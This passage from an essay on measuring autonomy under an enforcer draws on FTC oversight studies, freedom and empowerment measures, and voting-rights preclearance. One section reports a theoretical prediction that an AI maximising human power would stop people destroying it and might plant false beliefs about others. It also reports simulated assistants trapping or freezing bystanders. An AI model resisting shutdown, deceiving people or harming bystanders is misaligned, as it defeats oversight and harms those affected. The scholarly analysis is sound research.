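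After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell from 46 to 38. The commission had many proceedings under way and could not quickly change direction. Its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, may not have wanted to, since he had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the consumer legislation. Weingast and Moran conclude that in 1979 a new subcommittee was reversing the policies of the old one, rather than Congress catching up with a runaway agency. As late as 1977, Congress had been scolding the commission for moving too slowly.

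The clash is good evidence that the commission's earlier peace with Congress depended on sharing the subcommittee's aims, but weaker evidence that the commission had been obeying. The statistics stop in 1976, before the turnover, so they cover only the years when the two sides got along. Weingast and Moran published the full analysis as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a page of graduate students' notes, it had serious statistical problems and they later redid it with a colleague.

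Two readers offered other explanations in *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, a set of letters to Regulation, the magazine that had published the 1982 article. Paul Chassy, of Catholic University's law school, said Robinson-Patman cases fell because a chairman left, and consumer cases fell because the commission switched from individual cases to general rules. He also noted that Wendell Ford, who took over the subcommittee in 1977, had a low liberal rating but a good record on consumer protection. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that the study left out the House of Representatives, and that business lobbying and public attitudes to regulation were also changing then. But he agreed that the commission had mostly stayed within what it believed Congress wanted, and that committees had left it alone because they thought it was performing well.

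The political scientist Terry Moe gave the president a larger role. He argued in a 1987 critique, summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, that Richard Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out patronage staff and made the commission an active consumer agency, while Congress mostly went along. If Moe is right, the match between the commission and the subcommittee may have owed more to the White House than to fear of senators.

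None of these objections shows that an agency with few hearings is independent. According to Caughey and colleagues, Roderick Kiewiet and McCubbins made the general point in 1991 that an agent so responsive that its superior never punishes or reverses it looks identical to an agent that no one can control. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that Congress often keeps control even when it seems to have given its power away. It can write the terms of the delegation carefully, choose agents who share its aims, require reports, or have other institutions check the agent, according to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*. Careful terms and selection take effect before the agent acts, so they leave no interventions to count.

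McCubbins gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress originally required the commission to contract out the writing of its rules but did not give it enough money to do so. Only groups willing to pay for the work themselves could write the rules, so Congress had shaped the outcome in advance without overruling anyone.

An authority may also fail to intervene because it isn't paying attention. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguish "police patrol" oversight, where legislators look for misbehaviour, from "fire alarm" oversight, where they wait for complaints. Congress mostly waits, so an agency may escape intervention because nobody with influence minded what it did. A superintelligence that could watch everything would need complaints less, so when it didn't intervene, it would more often have chosen not to.

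### One record, several explanations

Cases B and C in the ten towns leave identical records. The ten levels are the same, and there are no interventions because every choice is below the true limit of 8. Towns hold back in Case B because they believe the limit is 4, but they don't hold back in Case C.

Cases B and C are observationally equivalent, so even a thousand years of the same kind of records could not distinguish them. Ten towns that had arrived at Case C's preferences without any influence from the enforcer would also produce matching records, yet those towns would have full substantive autonomy.

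Counting interventions can even make the less autonomous case look more autonomous. Suppose the two towns in Case A that prefer 9 and 10 acted on those preferences every year, and the enforcer reset them to 8 each time. Case A would have twenty interventions in a decade and Case B would have none, although most towns get exactly what they want in Case A but not in Case B.

### When local actors do not behave as expected

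The four-step argument depends on local actors correctly predicting the enforcer's response, and they may get it wrong. An actor that overestimates the width of the zone will run into interventions that correct its mistake, as the FTC did when its overseers changed faster than its caseload. An actor that underestimates it gives up things it could have had, as in Case B, and can keep doing so indefinitely because nothing in the record exposes the mistake.

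Some actors also do not much mind an intervention. Caughey and colleagues note that an action that someone later reverses may still be law until then, so an agency may decide that a temporary success is worth having. In Case A, the most ambitious towns lose nothing by asking for 9 and 10 if the enforcer only sets them back to 8.

How much a lack of interventions proves therefore depends on how severely the enforcer responds. If towns faced nothing worse than a reset, those that wanted something else would have little reason to hide it, so a lack of interventions would be better evidence of real agreement. It would be much weaker evidence under an enforcer that punished heavily. Caughey and colleagues point out that if a punishment deters well enough, nobody may ever see it carried out.

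An actor may also change what the authority wants, as the agencies Carpenter studied did by building reputations and coalitions. Caughey and colleagues call such shifts signs of "bureaucratic autonomy of the deepest sort". There is a hint of this in the FTC's history, since Chassy recalled that the commission's Republican leaders had lobbied strongly for the laws that expanded its authority. When an agency and its overseers agree, the overseers may be the ones who changed their position. The record contains no interventions either way, and a correlation between their positions does not show who persuaded whom.

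### A threat that backfired

An authority's threat can clearly influence people without pushing them towards what the authority wants. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a threat that had the opposite effect on European freight companies.

In the 1990s these companies used many incompatible containers. The standard international container wasted space when it carried European pallets, and road, rail, sea and canal operators had developed different alternatives. Firms that combined road and rail transport began working on a common design in a committee of the European Committee for Standardization, a private standards body. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on the main dimensions of a container that would have held up to 33 pallets, against 25 for the comparable international one.

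In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official standard, which firms could still ignore. It hinted that it might later subsidise or require the design's use, but would not say what it planned, and rumours spread that firms would have to phase out their other containers. Meyer, drawing on 18 interviews, found that the industry took the threat very seriously.

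The agreement then broke down. Road, short-sea and canal operators had stayed out of the committee because taking part was expensive. Once it seemed the standard might become compulsory, they joined to change or block it, and the committee never voted. Opponents also lobbied the EU's legislators. The European Parliament supported the proposal but made the container too narrow for pallets, the Council dropped it after one round of discussion, and the Commission withdrew it in March 2008.

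Meyer argues that research on the shadow of hierarchy wrongly assumes that firms want above all to avoid regulation. A firm may welcome a rule that hurts its competitors. He also argues that firms with different interests can often agree on rules only in a small group, and that a threat of legislation gives the other firms a reason to join.

This is a single case, and the Commission's own transport policy changed during those years, which helped defeat the proposal. In other cases, opponents of an enforcer might have no parliament to appeal to. Still, the Commission never enacted the legislation it had hinted at, so a count of interventions would be zero even though the threat had changed who took part and wrecked their agreement. Checking whether firms had moved closer to the Commission's wishes would also have missed the influence, because they had moved further away.

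### What would tell the cases apart

Cases B and C match only in their levels and interventions, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. A change in what the enforcer will accept could provide it. The table shows what the towns would choose if the enforcer announced a new limit and every town believed it.

| Case | Levels now | If the limit rises to 10 | If the limit falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
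| B: towns hold back | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| C: influenced leadership | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Loosening the limit separates the two cases, because the towns in Case B spread out and the towns in Case C stay where they are. Tightening it pushes both groups down to the same levels, so it does not reveal which had been holding back. The turnover on the FTC's subcommittee was closer to a tightening, since the new senators wanted less consumer activism than the commission was pursuing. It showed that Congress could punish the commission, but not whether the commission would have gone further in earlier years with nobody watching.

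Researchers often study agencies this way, by checking whether policy shifts when control of Congress or the presidency does. Caughey and colleagues warn that the method is limited to public controversies and misses intimidation behind the scenes. It also misleads if the agency itself caused the shift. Elections regularly give researchers new changes to study, but an enforcer with a fixed mandate might never provide one. Removing the enforcer would be the most extreme loosening, but observers usually could not try it safely and would have to estimate its effects.

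Independent evidence of what local actors want can also distinguish real autonomy from compliance in advance. *The Shadow Effect of Courts* uses archives and other documents to trace a sudden welfare reform in Norway, where people rarely take the government to court. A conflict inside the administration threatened to bring the matter before an international court, and the government changed the policy first so that the court would not have a case on which to build its case law. A search limited to rulings would not have revealed the court's influence.

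Investigators can also ask the people who make the decisions. Clinton (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 American agencies and bureaus to compare Congress's influence with the president's. Executives who adjust their plans to avoid intervention can say so even if no one ever intervenes. But officials who tailor their decisions to suit an enforcer may tailor their survey answers too, especially if the enforcer can read them.

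If the leaders answered honestly, an observer could quickly tell Case B from Case C, because leaders in Case B would name levels up to 10 and those in Case C would name none above 4. But honest answers would not distinguish Case C from towns that had come to the same preferences on their own, since the leaders of both would say they wanted what they had chosen. The observer would have to find out how the leaders came to power to tell those apart.

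## The range of options people can and do pursue

An observer can compare what a town could do with what it does, even if the enforcer has never intervened and nobody can read the leaders' minds. This requires distinguishing four ranges of options. The available range, or option set, is everything the town could choose and carry through. The believed range is what the town thinks it could carry through. The considered range is what its council and voters seriously discuss, and the pursued range is what they choose.

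These ranges can differ for several reasons. The believed range can be narrower than the available one, as in Case B. People may know that an option is open but never discuss it, out of habit or because their leaders don't raise it. They may also discuss an option and reject it. Self-governing people often reject options, but fear of the consequences can lead to the same decision. In Case C, the towns could choose any of eight levels but choose only from the lowest four.

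*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) uses the example of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. In its simplified account, the law did not require any passenger to give up a seat to another. Drivers still often told black passengers to stand so that white passengers could sit, and a passenger who refused risked arrest and the loss of her job. Rosa Parks, who refused on 1 December 1955, was one of only a handful of women who dared to. Measuring freedom by listing the available options would count all the passengers as free to refuse, even though very few could bear the consequences.

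### Counting options

The simplest measure of the available range is the number of options in it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible rules lead to exactly this measure. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets the rules out for menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
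2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof starts with the menus {a, b} and {c, d}. Rule 1 makes {a} equal to {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Rule 1 also makes {b} equal to {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} and {c, d} are equal, and the same steps work for larger menus of equal size. Rule 2 puts {a, b} above {a}, and adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so an extra option always increases freedom. Menus therefore rank by size alone. By this measure, each of the ten towns has ten options without the enforcer and eight in Cases A, B and C.

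Critics usually object that counting options treats trivial ones like important ones. An enforcer could raise a town's score by taking away control of its schools and offering it a choice of fifty street lamp colours instead. Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered the counting rule naive and took their theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms.

Foster traces the problem to rule 1. When he weakens the other two rules, the remaining rankings either count options, sometimes only up to a ceiling, or treat all menus as equal. Rule 1 is hard to defend if we know anything about what people want, because it ranks a menu containing only prison as equal to one containing only a good job. Economists have traditionally judged a menu by its best option instead. This solves the problem of trivial options, but it gives no value to any option except the favourite.

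### The spread of choices

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, measured the options people choose instead of the ones they have. He used entropy, a measure in bits of how widely choices are spread. If a share *p*ᵢ of people choose option *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The entropy of people's choices is 0 when everyone chooses the same thing and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when choices are spread evenly over *n* options. Suppes calculated it for the popular vote in American presidential elections. By this measure, the freest elections were those of 1860 and 1912, which each had four strong candidates and an entropy of 1.87 bits. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's landslide of 1964, at 0.98 bits.

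Without an enforcer, the ten towns choose ten different levels, so the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In Case A, seven levels have one town each and level 8 has three:

7 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 2.85 bits

In Cases B and C, three levels have one town each and level 4 has seven:

3 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) = 1.36 bits

The measure fails to detect the lack of choice in Case D. The lottery gives the towns no say, but each level appears once, so the entropy is again 3.32 bits. Suppes accepted that his measure does not identify causes, and compared it to measuring a body's speed without knowing the forces that set it moving. Critics might prefer to examine how free a campaign was before calling a landslide unfree. Suppes expected that examination to agree with the election results in most cases, and pointed out that results are much easier to measure. His expectation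 is reasonable for competitive elections, but an enforcer could produce any spread of results it wanted.

In *The Concept of Statistical Freedom and its Application to Social Mobility* (1955), the economist André Gabor tried to account for imposed diversity. He defined freedom as diversity multiplied by independence, where independence falls as a named factor, such as occupation, predicts people's choices better. In an invented pair of student elections, diversity fell from 0.42 to 0.38, but measured freedom rose from 0.27 to 0.32 because votes depended less on what the students were studying. If an authority's orders fully explain the variation in people's choices, measured freedom is zero however diverse those choices are, which is the right answer for Case D.

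Gabor's correction works only if the factor varies within the group. All ten towns in Case B live under the same enforcer and share the same false belief, so neither factor can be correlated with differences in their choices. In Case C, the enforcer influenced the leaders of six towns, and all six chose level 4. An investigator would notice this pattern only if they knew which towns those were.

### Empowerment

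Researchers in artificial life and AI have a measure of what an actor could do, which they call empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general way to say how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings. Counting its possible actions would not be enough, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results. They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication, treating an actor's actions *A* as a message sent and what it later senses, *S*, as the message received:

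empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the number of bits the result carries about the action. *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the results, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the actor could distribute its choices among its actions. Empowerment therefore describes potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani emphasise in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), and does not depend on what the actor then does.

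For a town, the action is the level it asks for and the result is the level it gets. In Cases A, B and C, a town that asks for 1 to 8 gets that level, and a town that asks for 9 or 10 gets 8. The action fully determines the result, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is 0. The mutual information is highest when all eight results are equally likely, which gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The towns in Case B never ask for more than 4, but their empowerment is still 3 bits because they would get 5 to 8 if they asked. In Case D, what a town asks for doesn't affect the result, so its empowerment is 0.

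| Case | Options per town | Entropy of the levels | Empowerment of each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| A: known limit of 8 | 8 | 2.85 bits | 3 bits |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 8 | 1.36 bits | 3 bits |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 8 | 1.36 bits | 3 bits |
| D: assignment by lot | 1 | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom connects entropy and empowerment. It is the mutual information between what people choose and what happens to them, calculated from their actual pattern of choices, whereas empowerment uses the pattern that maximizes it. When people control their results perfectly, Rommeswinkel's measure equals Suppes's entropy. In Cases A, B and C, then, entropy measures how much control the towns exercise as a group, and empowerment measures the most they could exercise.

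The gap between them is 0.15 bits in Case A, where three towns end up at level 8, and 1.64 bits in Cases B and C. A large gap shows that the enforcer's actual limit does not explain why the towns' choices are so similar. The cause could be a false belief or influenced leaders, or most of the towns could sincerely like level 4. An investigator can use the gap to decide where to look and to measure how much there is to explain.

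Empowerment has the same problem with trivial options as counting does. A choice among fifty street lamp colours measures log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, nearly twice the total for everything the towns can choose in Case A. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature living in darkness that can make a flash its own eyes can see. This ability adds to its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

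### False positives

An investigator can also find control where there is none. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a computational study of what makes something an agent, includes two checks against this error.

The first check uses a system that keeps changing but has only one possible action. Its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two or three steps, as it should be, because activity alone is not control. In the second check, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent's empowerment is therefore 0 bits, but the calculation gives 1 bit if the investigator wrongly models the schedule as the agent's choice.

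The same mistake is easy to make with the towns. Someone who mistook the lots in Case D for the towns' own decisions would credit each town with 3.32 bits. Or suppose the enforcer sets a town's budget each year, and the council first approves the figure it has been told to expect. The budget would always match the vote, but the council would have no control over it if the enforcer would have set the same budget regardless of the vote. To avoid the mistake, we need to know what would happen if the council voted differently.

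Tsiokos also counts only those sequences of actions whose total cost is within the agent's budget. This brings the measure closer to real life, since the consequences of refusing on the Montgomery buses were more than most passengers could bear. Empowerment also depends on the time span measured. In two versions of one simulated world, the agent had the same empowerment over a single step, 1.05 bits. Over two steps, it had 1.66 bits in the version where the effect of a move depended on its timing and 1.12 bits in the other. An investigator who looked at a town's decisions one at a time could miss power that comes from combining them.

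### Adapted preferences

Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher. In one version, which Foster calls agenda manipulation, society has closed civil engineering, the job she prefers, to women. In another, called preference manipulation, pressure from a village chief distorts her preferences. In another, called choice manipulation, an official makes the choice for her. Cases A, C and D are rough equivalents for towns. Case B doesn't fit any of these types, because the towns keep their options, preferences and right to choose, and a false belief is enough to hold them back.

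Judging freedom by whether people get what they want is a problem when their preferences can be manipulated. Isaiah Berlin argued in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) that if freedom consisted in satisfying desires, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to lose the desires he did not intend to satisfy, and a contented slave would count as free. Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination, developed the argument in a 2011 article on Berlin, where he argues that a prisoner cannot free himself by coming to like his cell. Pettit concludes that a person chooses freely only if all the options are open, not just the one the person prefers.

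Suppose the enforcer in Case C lowered the limit from 8 to 4 after influencing the towns' leaders. No town would change its plans, so the entropy would stay at 1.36 bits. But the number of options would fall from eight to four, and each town's empowerment from 3 bits to 2. Berlin and Pettit would count this as a loss of freedom, though measures of what people choose would not show it.

The opposite view is that options nobody wants matter little. Gabor imagines a restaurant where no diner orders wine No. 27, and the bin later turns out to have been empty. Some diners might resent losing the option, but he denies that their resentment has anything to do with freedom in a realistic sense. He and the physicist Dennis Gabor had taken the same position in *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom* (1954), which recognises an alternative only if some fraction of a population chooses it. The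 argument has some force, since almost nobody wants to release an engineered plague, and an enforcer that rules it out takes away little that people value.

Foster discusses an approach between these positions. People's wants can change, so an option they do not want now may matter later. The approach therefore treats one menu as offering at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might come to have. Only the favourite option matters if the person can have just one preference. If every preference is possible, every option matters, and one way of extending the approach to rank all menus amounts to counting the options.

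Much of the disagreement, then, is about which preferences to take seriously. Levels 5 to 8 matter in Case C because six towns used to want more than level 4, and their next leaders might want it again. It is much harder to imagine a town reasonably wanting a plague. But someone has to decide which preferences are plausible, and if an enforcer had shaped people's wants for several generations, the older wants might no longer seem plausible to anyone.

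### Power to reach a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should aim to preserve human power and share it fairly. They reject channel capacity as the measure of power because it ignores whether people can reach their goals and assumes that they make no mistakes. Their alternative starts from a wide list of possible goals and does not try to guess which of them a person has. For each goal *g*, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. A person's power is then

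*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (the suggested value is 2), so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Someone who could reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits.

If the goals are the ten levels, a town in Case A or C could reach eight of them, so it has 3 bits. In Case B, a town that wanted level 6 would stop at 4 because of its false belief. It could reach only four goals, so it has 2 bits. This measure separates Case B from Case C, which neither entropy nor empowerment can do. But it requires a model of how a town would behave if it wanted something else. It also does not distinguish influenced leaders from leaders who came to like level 4 on their own, because the formula does not include the goals people actually have.

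Heitzig and Potham combine the power of many people using −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where *I* is each person's power in bits and the sum is over everyone. A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 2, no gain to three people who started with one bit of choice each can make up for taking a fourth person's only bit.

They then work out what an AI system with this objective would tend to do. The work is theoretical and uses toy models, with no experiments. Such a system would often make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. An enforcer that credibly committed to a limit of 8 would correct the false belief in Case B and raise each town's power to 3 bits. The system would also ask people to confirm irreversible commands and avoid offering so many options that they choose badly.

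Some other predictions are less reassuring. The system would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make cooperation fail. Towns under such an enforcer could score highly for power while being deceived and unable to retire it.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect this measure to empowerment through "goal revelation", the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that goal revelation never exceeds empowerment and has a lower bound that rises with the person's power to reach goals.

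If an observer initially considers each of the ten levels equally likely to be a town's goal, goal revelation is 2.85 bits in Cases A and C. It is 1.36 bits in Case B, where a town would choose level 4 whether it wanted 4 or anything higher. Goals can stay hidden either because different goals lead to the same behaviour, as in Case B, or because different behaviour leads to the same result, as when the enforcer resets requests for 9 and 10 to 8.

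Neither high empowerment nor high goal revelation guarantees that people can get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximising empowerment may choose to give someone broad influence over things irrelevant to all their goals, as in the street-lamp problem. Goal revelation would be high if a machine gave every town the level just above the one it asked for, and level 1 to a town that asked for 10. An observer could work out what each town wanted, even though none of them got it. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. The safest evidence is therefore whether people reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring this in deployed systems by comparing how often people succeed with how often they would succeed by chance.

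### How helping one person can disempower another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI assistant that helps one person reduces a bystander's influence. The experiments used 400 randomly generated layouts of a small grid world with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach their own goals, while the assistant learned to help the user. Some versions of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and serve it.

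They measured the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state three steps later, using actual behaviour rather than the theoretical maximum. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander had less influence by this measure with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: serving the user's inferred goal |
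|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had instructions to harm the bystander, but some blocked its way, and one left it trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. The ability to freeze people was most damaging when the assistant served an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, and so had less reason to stop it.

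A further test on 110 layouts used an assistant trained to maximise the empowerment of both people together. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

The experiment is very different from politics, and the simulated bystanders could not change their strategy in response to the assistant. But it shows that a powerful system can take control away from people it is not trying to control, and that its objective can matter more than its strength. An enforcer that protected some towns could take control away from others in the same way.

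The measure also detects a loss that a list of reachable results would not show. If an enforcer supplied everything a town needed regardless of what the town decided, the same results would occur, but they would no longer depend on the town's choices.

The percentages depend heavily on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze them, so the bystander may be worse off with it than with no assistant. This may partly explain why the lowest rate, 27%, came from an assistant with the power to freeze.

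## What would happen without the enforcer

If an enforcer explains what a town does, the town would do something else in the enforcer's absence. An observer can therefore compare what a local actor does with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if one stated thing were different, here the presence of the enforcer. For *n* towns, let *x*ᵢ be the level town *i* has now and *y*ᵢ the level it would choose without the enforcer. The removal share is

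*R* = (number of towns where *x*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ) / *n*

Suppose the enforcer disappears, every town knows it, and nothing else changes. In Case A, the towns that prefer 9 and 10 move up from 8. In Case B, the six towns that prefer 5 to 10 all leave level 4. In Case C, no town moves. In Case D, the lottery gives a town its preferred level one time in ten, so nine towns move on average.

| Case | Towns that change level | Removal share | Average move per town |
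|---|---|---|---|
| A: known limit of 8 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 levels |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 2.1 levels |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 levels |
| D: assignment by lot | 9 of 10 on average | 0.9 | 3.3 levels |

Removing the enforcer separates Case B from Case C, as raising the limit to 10 does, and it also detects the lottery in Case D. But it makes Case C look like the freest of the four, because the leaders the enforcer helped into office stay there and still prefer level 4.

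A record of what the towns wanted before the enforcer arrived would expose this. If old council votes or surveys show preferences ranging from 1 to 10, six of the ten towns in Case C now choose something they did not originally want. That is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because people also change their minds for ordinary reasons, such as an accident with a powerful technology. The investigator would want to compare these towns with similar ones that never had an enforcer. If only the supervised towns had converged on level 4, the enforcer's influence would be the most likely explanation. This comparison would be impossible if the enforcer covered the whole world.

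### Federal approval of voting rules

In 2013 the United States ended federal "preclearance" of voting rules in some of its states, and researchers have been measuring the effects since. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) describes how preclearance worked under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 2 of the Act bans racial discrimination in voting throughout the country, while Section 5 required preclearance in the places with the worst histories of discrimination. A formula selected places that had used devices such as literacy tests and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered by November 1964. Most were in the South, and Congress later added Texas, Arizona, Alaska and scattered counties elsewhere.

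A covered state, county or town could not change any voting rule until the Department of Justice or a federal court in Washington agreed that the change had no racially discriminatory purpose or effect. In the first years, covered places tried to get around the Act by redrawing districts or turning elected posts into appointed ones. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that those changes also needed approval.

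Federal officials seldom refused. The department reviewed 556,268 proposed changes between 1965 and 2013. From 1982 to 2005 it objected to about 2,300 out of some 400,000, or roughly one in 174, and asked for more information in almost 14,000 cases. From 2000 to 2012 it objected only 76 times, about six times a year.

In *Shelby County v. Holder*, a county in Alabama argued that preclearance had become an undue burden. Literacy tests were long gone, and Black and white voters in the southern states that the Act first targeted had been registering and voting at roughly equal rates since the 1980s. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2013, by five to four, and struck down the coverage formula. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that discarding preclearance was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Section 5 survived, but it has no effect until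 Congress writes a new formula, which it has not done.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same quiet record. Komisarchik and White note that a fall in submissions could reflect officials anticipating the federal response. They also cite evidence that federal influence extended beyond the rules that needed approval. A 2012 experiment found that local election officials across the country discriminated by ethnicity when answering voters' questions, but it did not find this in covered places, even though preclearance did not apply to such answers. When other researchers repeated the experiment after 2013, the formerly covered places no longer differed noticeably from the rest.

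### What the states did next

Within a day of the ruling, the Texas attorney general announced that a voter identification law blocked by federal review would take effect immediately. North Carolina soon passed a law that required photo identification, shortened early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 for targeting Black voters with "almost surgical precision".

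Other states were also tightening their rules at the time, so Komisarchik and White used a method called difference-in-differences to isolate the effect of the ruling. They measured how much each outcome changed in formerly covered places after 2013 and subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if the Court had left preclearance in place. Their trends before 2013 were similar for most outcomes, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

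The table gives their main estimates. A negative figure for a gap means that Black participation fell relative to white participation.

| Outcome | Extra change in formerly covered places | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| State has any voter ID law | −3.8 points | 9.8 |
| State has a photo ID law | +44.3 points | 15.1 |
| State has a strict ID law | +24.9 points | 13.0 |
| Share of registered voters removed from the rolls | +2.3 points | 1.3 |
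| Rejected provisional ballots as a share of all votes | +0.01 points | 0.1 |
| Poll workers per 1,000 registered voters | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Black–white registration gap | −0.4 points | 1.0 |
| Black–white turnout gap | −0.7 points | 0.8 |

The rise in photo ID laws is the clearest result. Komisarchik and White count nine states as covered, so the 44-point rise is equivalent to about four of them adopting a photo ID law because of the ruling. The share with any ID law hardly changed because nearly all of these states already had one. The authority had objected to fewer than one in a hundred changes, but it was still holding back a substantial share of the states on an issue they cared about.

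However, this is better evidence of direct control than of anticipated reactions, because states had already tried to pass some of these laws and federal officials had blocked or suspended them. Local administration is a better test of whether officials had been holding back on their own, since counties did not usually need approval for each decision under existing rules. The evidence there is mixed. Counties seem to have removed more people from the rolls, but the estimate is too noisy to rule out chance. The number of poll workers rose, contrary to critics' fears, but mostly in the pandemic election of 2020.

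### Why the studies of turnout disagree

Komisarchik and White studied turnout using voter records from about 3,100 counties, some 900 of them formerly covered, for every federal election from 2008 to 2020. They found that the turnout gap between Black and white voters did not clearly widen. Turnout rose among white, Black and Hispanic voters, and formerly covered places were about as likely as before to have Black or Democratic members of Congress.

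Their main explanation is that the new rules were too weak to do much. Literacy tests had once kept almost all Black citizens from voting in parts of the South, but most voters today have identification. In the studies they cite, under 0.5 per cent of voters voted without it. They found only slight signs that campaigners had offset the new laws by mobilising minority voters.

Kevin Morris and Michael Miller reached a gloomier conclusion in a study associated with the Brennan Center, a think tank that advocates for voting rights. *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller, 2025) summarises an analysis of nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022. The gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew everywhere after 2012, but twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar ones elsewhere. Votebeat's *Shelby County decision widened racial gap in voter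 turnout, new study finds* reports their estimate that the ruling caused about half of the growth in the formerly covered counties. The effect was largest where the Department of Justice had once blocked a policy, as one would expect if local governments had returned to plans that the department had stopped.

According to Komisarchik and White, the two studies differ mainly because they weight counties differently. Their analysis gives more weight to counties with more Black citizens, while Morris and Miller's main analysis counts every county equally. When Morris and Miller use a similar specification, they get similar results. Suppose the gap widens by 3 points in nine rural counties with 1,000 Black voters each and does not change in a city with 91,000. The average widening is then 2.7 points if every county counts equally, but 0.27 points if counties are weighted by Black voters. Morris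 and Miller find weaker effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where they say local officials worked hard to keep voting accessible.

Weighting by population makes sense if the question is what happened to the average Black voter. Komisarchik and White also note that researchers often have to guess voters' race from names and neighbourhoods, which is hardest where few minority voters live. But if the question is whether local governments behaved differently without supervision, it is reasonable to count each county once, because each is a local actor. The years covered also matter. Morris and Miller include 2022, and the gap in Komisarchik and White's data already looked somewhat worse in 2020, though they hesitate to treat that as a turning point.

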